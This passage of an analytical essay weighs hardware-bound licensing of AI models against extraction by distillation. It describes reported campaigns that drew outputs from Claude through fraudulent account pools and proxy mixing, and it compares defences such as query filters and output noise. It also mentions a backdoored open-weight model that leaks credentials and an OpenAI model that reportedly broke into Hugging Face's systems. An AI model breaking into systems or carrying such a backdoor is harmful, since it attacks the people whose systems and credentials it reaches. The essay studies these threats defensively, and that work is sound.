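With d = 1,000, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the attacker needs about 10 million answers. Halving ε quadruples that number.

The theorem assumes that the family of candidates contains the original model and that the attacker's inputs are independent random samples. It also assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting candidate, however much computation the search takes.

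Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep N below a bound of this form. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for one kind of attacker. Another attacker may need far fewer, for example by choosing inputs carefully or starting from a model that is already good.

The bound gives no usable number for a large language model. C is unknown, and researchers have only loose estimates of d for such models. If C is 1 and d equals the number of weights, a model with 70 billion weights gives a bound of 700 trillion answers at the same accuracy. A limit just below that would prevent nothing, since real campaigns have collected at most tens of millions of answers. Language models also write text, partly at random, instead of returning one score, and a single long answer contains hundreds of word choices to learn from. A competitor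 also usually wants to copy particular skills rather than match the model on every input.

### How many answers real campaigns collected

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. In June, Freifeld reported a larger campaign lasting about six weeks in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The table compares the number of answers collected in these campaigns with the number that busy hospitals would collect in ordinary work.

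| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | One hospital at 2,000 scans a day | 200 such hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 75 days | 9 hours |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 4.7 years | 9 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 18 years | 33 days |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 39 years | 72 days |

These are Anthropic's counts of what the companies collected, which may be more than they needed. A chest-scan model does only one job, so copying it would probably take fewer answers than copying Claude's programming skill.

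Sources disagree about how much the campaigns achieved. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up part of a rival's training but cannot copy a model wholesale. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. A White House memo from the same month likewise said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September, by contrast, three US security agencies called distillation the core of how six Chinese companies build their models, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. The disagreement matters less to a licensor than it seems, because a cheaper substitute that does one valuable job can take customers without matching all of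 the original's capabilities.

A use limit low enough to prevent this would often make the licence too restrictive to sell. A hospital that reads 2,000 scans a day needs 730,000 uses a year, almost five times DeepSeek's total. A clinic limited to 1,000 scans a month would need more than 12 years to collect 150,000 answers, by which time the model would be obsolete. Limits therefore protect a model best when each customer needs far fewer answers than it takes to build a good substitute.

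Charging for each use doesn't deter extraction if the price is low. In MLCapsule's example, 1,000 queries cost $1.50, so 150,000 would cost $225 and 28.8 million would cost $43,200.

The owner can also make each answer less useful for training another model. A diagnostic model could return "pneumonia" without a probability, though a doctor may want it. A language model could hide its reasoning, but Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

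### Pooled allowances

A limit on each customer does little if customers combine their answers. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day, which an ordinary office worker might exceed. If 200 hospitals were each limited to 1,000 scans a month, they could together collect 200,000 answers a month.

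Anthropic caught DeepSeek partly by comparing accounts, which had matching patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The program in a hospital's enclave can check only that hospital's queries. The owner could have each enclave send a summary of its queries when it renews its lease, but a hospital's summary would reveal something about its patients or its work, and a ship without a connection could not send one.

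Hardware-bound licensing does make it harder to create fake customers. Someone who opens 24,000 online accounts needs only names and payment details, but under chip binding they would need 24,000 processors. Hanzlik and colleagues add that each enclave belongs to a particular person and takes some effort to set up, so a provider can identify and expel an abuser. An owner with 200 hospitals as customers can check each one before it signs. Checking customers seems a better defence against pooling than a lower usage limit, although it doesn't stop a real hospital from selling its archive of scans and readings to someone training a substitute.

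### Copied answers and resold access

The counter records how many answers the model produces, not how many people use them. Suppose an accounting firm is licensed for 1,000 uses of a language model. It could ask the 1,000 most common tax questions, store the answers and sell them to 50,000 clients, and the counter would correctly show 1,000 uses. Chest readings are less valuable to resell because each concerns one patient, but they can still be used as training data.

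The hospital could also read scans from other clinics for a fee. Each scan uses up part of the hospital's allowance, so the owner gets paid for it. However, the owner loses money if the hospital bought its uses at a discount that the clinics would not have received. The owner also loses control over who uses the model if the hospital serves a clinic that the owner would have refused.

Resellers already pass other people's requests to online models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but proxy services resell access there. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. It would be similarly hard for an enclave to detect an insurer's scans if a hospital mixed them with its own.

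### Filters and purpose

The program in an enclave can inspect every input and output, but these don't show why someone wants the answer. The data-analysis prompt that Anthropic quotes could come from a market researcher or from a company training a rival model. Some purposes become known only after the outputs have been used. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

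A filter can still block certain content or detect certain patterns of use. Hanzlik and colleagues built three defences into MLCapsule and measured the time each adds to a query.

| Defence | What it does | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Query classifier | Refuses inputs designed to reveal the model's architecture | 0.832 ms |
| Prada | Detects a series of queries typical of extraction | 35 ms to 2.2 s, depending on image size |
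| Noisy scores | Hides whether a particular record was in the training data | 0.026 ms |

Prada, which other researchers invented, adds a query to its stored set if it is different enough from the earlier ones. Ordinary queries add to the set at a steady rate, while extraction queries mostly don't. The times in the table are for a set of 3,000 images, which corresponds to about 5,000 ordinary queries, or two and a half days of the hospital's use. After a year the set would hold about 438,000 images, and if the time grew in proportion, the slowest case would take more than five minutes per query. Current enclaves have far more memory than the one in the test. The program could also discard old queries, but a patient attacker could then spread the extraction over several months.

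The noise defence protects patients whose scans the owner used for training. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker can use high confidence to guess that a person's scan was among them. MLCapsule mixes the model's scores P with a fixed set of scores T, such as the share of each diagnosis in the training data:

P′ = (1 − cα)P + cαT, where α = 1 − η(P)/log|P|

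Here η(P) is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how uncertain they are, and |P| is the number of possible diagnoses. Confident answers therefore get more noise. The owner sets c between 0 and 1. In a test on an image model, c near 0.5 left the attacker doing no better than random guessing and didn't change the predicted labels. But if the hospital's model gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and 10% of the training scans showed pneumonia, the doctor would see 69% with c = 0.5. The label is still "pneumonia", but a doctor might treat a patient differently at 69% than at 90%.

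Filters also block legitimate work. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of inputs, the hospital loses 20 readings a day. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After an experimental OpenAI model reportedly broke into the company's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with online models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

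The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. That would be dangerous in a diagnostic model, so the program should refuse openly.

Filters need updates as people find new ways round them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise using filters that an organisation can change quickly, since retraining and redistributing a model may take too long. The owner could send the filter to the enclave as signed data, separately from the program, and refuse to renew the lease until the hospital installed the latest version. A copy that works offline would keep its old filter until the lease ended.

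### What recipients object to

The hospital can also lose a model it has paid for through no fault of its own. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its two most powerful models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that screening users was so complicated that the company temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. A hospital with a local copy and a one-day lease could lose its model almost as fast. The article also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, which connects customers to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so price probably mattered more than fear of losing access.

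Owners can offer longer leases so that the hospital can keep using the model during a dispute, but this weakens their power to withdraw it. The hospital also depends on the chip maker to keep supporting its enclaves. Intel stopped supporting the enclaves that people needed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on their computers.

If the owner goes bankrupt, an escrow agent could take over the key broker or give customers the weights key. The hospital should insist on this escrow arrangement in the contract before it relies on the model. The owner's creditors may oppose giving customers the key, since the weights could be the company's most valuable remaining asset.

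Recipients can't examine encrypted weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that anyone, including security researchers and government evaluators, can examine and test open weights. Hanzlik and colleagues let recipients inspect the enclave's program, but a hidden fault could be in the weights. The hospital can test the model's behaviour, but every test uses part of its allowance. A separate allowance for testing would solve that, though the hospital could also use it for extraction.

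Open weights make inspection possible but not easy. Help Net Security describes how researchers hid a backdoor in an open-weight model, which leaked a project's credentials when triggered. The researchers warned that almost no current tools would detect it. The hospital therefore loses less by not having the weights than the objection suggests, at least until inspection methods improve.

Many recipients also want to adapt a model to their own data. The owner's program could allow this inside the enclave by training a small addition to the weights and sealing it. The hospital could still do only the kinds of training the program offers, and could not use its addition after the licence ended. The owner has reason to restrict training because retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

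A hardware lock can also block uses that the law allows. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but has exceptions for security testing and for making programs work together. Temporary exceptions, which the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years, have covered the repair of medical devices. In the EU, Article 5(3) of the 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user study how a program works while running it, whatever the contract says. It isn't settled whether weights count as a copyrighted work in the United States or as part of a program in the EU. Even if they do, an exception only removes a legal penalty, without giving the researcher or repairer a key.

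Owners could offer supervised access instead. Toner suggests that independent auditors could examine sensitive information at an AI company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. This would allow serious research, but if the arrangement is voluntary, the owner chooses the researchers and can refuse critics.

### Locked copies and the dispute over open weights

Owners' best reply to these objections is that the hospital might otherwise get no local copy. Cheng and colleagues argue that organisations with confidential data now have to choose between using inferior models and sending their data to someone else. A controlled copy would also stay the same until the hospital accepted an update, while an online provider can change a model without asking. The Gemini and Claude offerings of 2026 support the owners' argument, because Google and Anthropic keep the weights of those models closed.

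The argument became more important in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's release led dozens of companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that open-weight models let customers control their data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

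Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that the company had never advocated banning open weights. But he repeated his concern about losing control of released weights and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have commercial interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that many of the letter's backers profit from open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

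*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release between open and closed, with openness depending on a model's risks. A hardware-bound licence could be one of those tiers. It would let customers control their data and let the owner withdraw the model, but it would not give customers the freedom to inspect and adapt the model that the letter's signatories want. It also would not affect Kimi K3 or any other model whose weights are already public.

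Whether recipients gain from such a tier depends on what the owner would otherwise have done. The hospital gains a local copy if the owner would have kept the model closed, but loses the right to inspect, change and keep the weights if the owner would have published them. Dawn reports that Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has stepped back from them, so companies may well lock models that they would once have released.

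The argument for sharing a model is weaker if its owner kept it closed because it could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single leak could cause the harm the owner wanted to prevent.
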